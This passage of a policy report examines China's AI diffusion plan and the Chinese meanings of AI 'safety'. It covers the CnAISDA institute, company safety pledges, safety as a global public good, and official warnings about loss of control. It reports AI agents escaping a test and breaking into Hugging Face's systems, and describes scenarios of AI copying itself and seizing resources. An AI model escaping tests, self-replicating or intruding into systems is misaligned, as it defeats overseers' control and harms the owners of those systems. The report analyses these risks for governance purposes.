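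More recent data weakens the funding part of Singer's argument. According to CCTV News, Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 182% of the total for all of 2025. But the number of deals was 78% of the previous year's, so the average deal more than doubled in size. Much of the new money may have gone to a few large companies instead of the small specialist firms that hospitals and factories would need.

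Figures for adoption vary enormously with what people count:

- **Individual users.** Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reported 602 million users in December 2025, above 42% of the population. By mid-2026 the number had passed 700 million, or more than half.
- **Manufacturers.** An industry ministry official said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).
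- **"Key industries".** The planning agency put the overall penetration rate above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which does not define the measure.
- **Companies' IT departments.** KPMG found that 81% of the Chinese companies it surveyed had deployed AI agents there, against 69% worldwide, according to another *China Focus* article from Xinhua (2026).

China could plausibly announce well before 2030 that it has reached 90% by the planning agency's measure. The figure for manufacturers is much more consistent with Singer's point that integration is difficult, although a factory that uses AI in one inspection camera might count as an adopter. The registry can't show how widely AI has been adopted, because most AI used inside factories and offices never needs a filing.

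In the later *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer still thinks the plan could fail for lack of money, but is more troubled that it could succeed too quickly. Graduates might lose the jobs they trained for before the government could respond, and youth unemployment was already above 17% in 2025. The AI+ plan itself calls for assessments of the risk to employment.

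## What Chinese officials and scientists mean by AI safety

Chinese leaders want people to use AI almost everywhere and insist that it be *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security". Officials often don't make clear which they mean, so researchers disagree about whether China shares the fear, common among Western AI scientists, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### One word, several worries

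In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for a new system to supervise AI. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) translates the clause more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Either translation could correctly use "security" instead of "safety". "Safety" suggests preventing machines from hurting people, as an aviation regulator does, whereas "security" could mean protecting computer networks from hackers or the Party from hostile information.

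Sheehan inferred the clause's meaning from the surrounding text. It follows passages on food, medicines and biological hazards, in a part of the document about public security and disaster relief. The plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that leaders meant large-scale threats to the public here, not content. This reading is convincing, but it doesn't show which threats they meant. The clause also comes directly after one on cybersecurity, and an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A later article in *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology", but its author was an official in Jiangsu Province, so it is weaker evidence of what the central leadership thinks.

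Chinese officials use *anquan* for at least three concerns about AI systems:

- political content, such as a chatbot's answer about Taiwan;
- ordinary harm from products and data, such as fraud, discrimination or leaked personal information; and
- catastrophe, if people lose control of an AI system or use one to kill on a large scale.

These concerns need different solutions. A list of blocked keywords can stop a chatbot from discussing Taiwan, but it won't stop an AI agent from copying itself to another computer. The content checks in the CAC's security assessment are therefore weak evidence of how China would handle a dangerous model.

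### The scientists behind China's safety institute

Worries about catastrophe from AI spread among Chinese scientists before officials took them up. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and had led the Politburo's first study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Academics often influence Chinese policy more than technology executives do, according to Sheehan, so papers like this may matter more than they would in Washington.

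Some of these scientists later helped to create CnAISDA, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents for their study of it, which Carnegie published that June. They credit a small group of well-connected experts:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest prize;
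- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council;
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and
- Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Yao is probably the most outspoken. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has raised the possibility of extinction at the UN Security Council. Xue signed two joint statements by Chinese and Western experts on extreme risks, and Fu has urged the leading AI powers to work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry.

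Not all Chinese scientists think the danger is urgent. At the conference where Yao gave his warning, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Fu disagrees with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, about models that anyone can download. Bengio thinks releasing powerful ones could be catastrophic. Fu accepts that open models may be easier to misuse, but argues that openness makes problems easier to find.

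CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and a network let the government avoid choosing one. In mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

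CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It had no evident power to test a company's model or stop its release, although some of its members ran their own tests. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

Singer and colleagues suggest that this group may have influenced leaders' thinking, and there is some evidence for it. In April 2025, two months after the group's launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. However, the timing alone doesn't establish that the group had an influence.

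An older phrase is easier to trace. In 2021, a government advisory committee that Xue chaired called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in 2023, and Xi repeated the idea in a speech in July 2026. The scientists evidently supplied some of the language, though leaders may have adopted it for diplomatic reasons.

Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They thought the push for economic growth would limit CnAISDA's influence at home. They expected little American interest in working with it and saw more scope for cooperation with other partners such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute had already approached Chinese organisations.

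### What did the companies promise?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States.

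Singer compared the pledge with the Seoul Commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies had signed that May. Both sets of companies promised to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal security teams. Some of the wording was identical. Singer also noted that the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were based on recommendations from the same Chinese alliance, so the new pledge might also lead to regulation.

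Singer acknowledged that the Chinese pledge, unlike the Seoul Commitments, does not commit companies to set red lines (levels of risk that their models should not cross) or to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached one. It covers data security and open-source models more fully. A company could therefore find that its model helps people make a biological weapon, report this, and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge.

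Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, objected in 2025 that Singer and others saw agreement where the two sides meant different things. Colville argued that for the Chinese state, safety includes the Party's control of information. The final version of the CAC's standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, still puts political content first. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standard.

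Colville also examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. The questions presented advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's named some but also praised official efforts.

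This is good evidence that political control is part of what Chinese regulators mean by safety, but much weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company has to censor its chatbot to launch it in China whether or not its engineers also fear a catastrophe. Singer's evidence is also limited, because similar wording doesn't show that the companies did what they promised. The two arguments are compatible, since a developer could test a model for both forbidden opinions and advice on nerve agents.

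Published tests would help show how seriously the companies take catastrophic risks. It would support Singer's reading if DeepSeek tested each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons or evade human control, published the results, and stated which result would stop a release. A law requiring such tests would be stronger evidence, because companies couldn't abandon them when competition increased. If companies published nothing of this kind and regulators kept checking mostly for content, that would support Colville's reading.

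The evidence so far is mixed. Members of CnAISDA have tested whether models would give advice on dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of some evaluations unclear. In 2024, Sheehan noted that universities did most of China's technical work on frontier safety and that companies published relatively little. But in early 2025, two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul Commitments, which committed them to red lines.

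### Safety knowledge as a public good

The two countries might benefit from sharing some knowledge about AI safety even if they define it differently. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers when sharing would make sense. Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, both affiliated with OCPL, led the paper. Its sixteen authors also include Singer, Sheehan, scholars from two Chinese universities and two staff members of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. One author is from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded OCPL. The authors did not have to agree with every point in the paper.

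The idea was already familiar in China. Xue had led the drafting of a Chinese report on it in July 2024, and Chinese and Western scientists endorsed it in Venice later that year, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

With a public good, one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate is an example. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good, because each catch leaves fewer for other boats. A satellite network is not one either, because its owner can refuse access.

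A low risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition of a public good well, since everyone would benefit from it. The things needed to achieve it often fit less well. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are limited, and the organizations that have them can withhold them. Any number of people can use the same method for testing models, but its inventor can keep it secret, so it becomes a public good only once somebody publishes it.

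The economic argument for sharing is that companies will otherwise invest too little. Suppose a new safety test would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million in expected losses. Together they would save $20 million, but any company that paid for the test alone would lose $6 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay. If one company expected to save $12 million, it would pay for the test itself and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could sometimes act like that company, paying out of self-interest for safety that also benefits others.

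They distinguish three ways in which countries could provide such goods:

- **Combined effort.** Shared testing standards work only if enough countries adopt them, because developers could otherwise move somewhere with easier rules.
- **The weakest link.** One careless developer could endanger everyone, so every country with an AI industry needs basic monitoring.
- **A single breakthrough.** If one laboratory found a reliable way to verify a model's behaviour, everyone else could use it.

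Rivals have the best reason to help each other in the weakest-link case. The United States would be safer if Chinese laboratories had good controls, and vice versa. Sheehan draws a similar comparison with the Cold War, when Washington shared with Moscow technology for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. He cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet invented an equivalent for AI.

The main difficulty is that safety research can also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think countries could share incident-response procedures, tools that detect harmful content and shutdown mechanisms without revealing much. They are more cautious about sharing alignment research, which tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and methods for supervising very advanced systems.

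The boundary is unclear even within the paper. It cites interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as an example of research that could make AI more powerful, but later lists interpretability tools among the work that countries could credibly separate from such research. Officials deciding what to share with a rival would need a clearer rule.

The paper acknowledges other problems. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the few companies and governments that build frontier AI avoid blame. Companies might spend less on safety research if they had to give the results away. Poorer countries might see safety requirements as another obstacle to development, as many saw limits on carbon emissions. The paper suggests using trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of a method, but it proposes a research agenda rather than a policy.

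An incident in July 2026 gave a small example of the benefits of open models. After OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the platform used an open Chinese model to investigate. More tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But attackers can also download an open model and modify it to carry out an attack.

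### What officials now say about losing control

Official language about catastrophe has become much more explicit since CnAISDA's launch. In September 2024, the CAC first included a loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework it oversaw. The framework stated that future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control could not be ruled out. In the September 2025 version, the CAC added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.

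A third version followed in September 2026. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that it names both loss of control and malicious use. It also warns that AI development may start to accelerate itself, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

The CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the power to make final decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the agencies may have been thinking more of ordinary malfunctions than of a threat to humanity.

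Chinese officials also still use *anquan* in its older sense. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for stronger AI security because American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was concerned about a foreign power's use of AI rather than AI that nobody controls.

The strongest warning appeared in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The author, writing as Qing Yuan, stated that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter article.

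According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives far more space to unequal access to AI, slow international negotiations and American export controls.

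In the essay, Qing Yuan wanted firm red lines and AI that always remains under human control, but advised countries to begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Under this plan, the two powers would build trust before dealing with the danger that Qing Yuan found most alarming.

Earlier that month the national planning agency had promised safety standards and ethical norms covering AI systems from development to use. Companies would get transition periods and sandboxes, in which they can try new products under lighter rules. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that developers and operators should also disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Sina Finance (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, the official who announced the plans, also wanted countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate their warnings about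 vulnerabilities. This is close to the sharing that Blomquist and colleagues had in mind.

Very little of this binds anyone yet.

| Document | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for generative AI, in effect since November 2025 | Political content, with some product and data harms | Binding in practice for public chatbots, through the filing process |
| Trial measure on ethics reviews, March 2026 | Product harms and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings | Binding |
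| Companies' pledge, December 2024 | Severe threats and data security | Voluntary |
| CAC safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | All three concerns | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Agents that malfunction or exceed their authority | Guidance |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | International governance, including threats to human survival | None |
| Planning agency's life-cycle standards, November 2026 | Not yet specified | None until agencies issue them |

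The ethics measure comes closest to a binding rule on loss of control, but it relies mainly on internal review. Neither it nor the filing process requires a company to show that a frontier model lacks dangerous capabilities. The planning agency could change this by making incident disclosure compulsory and including tests for such capabilities in the new standards.
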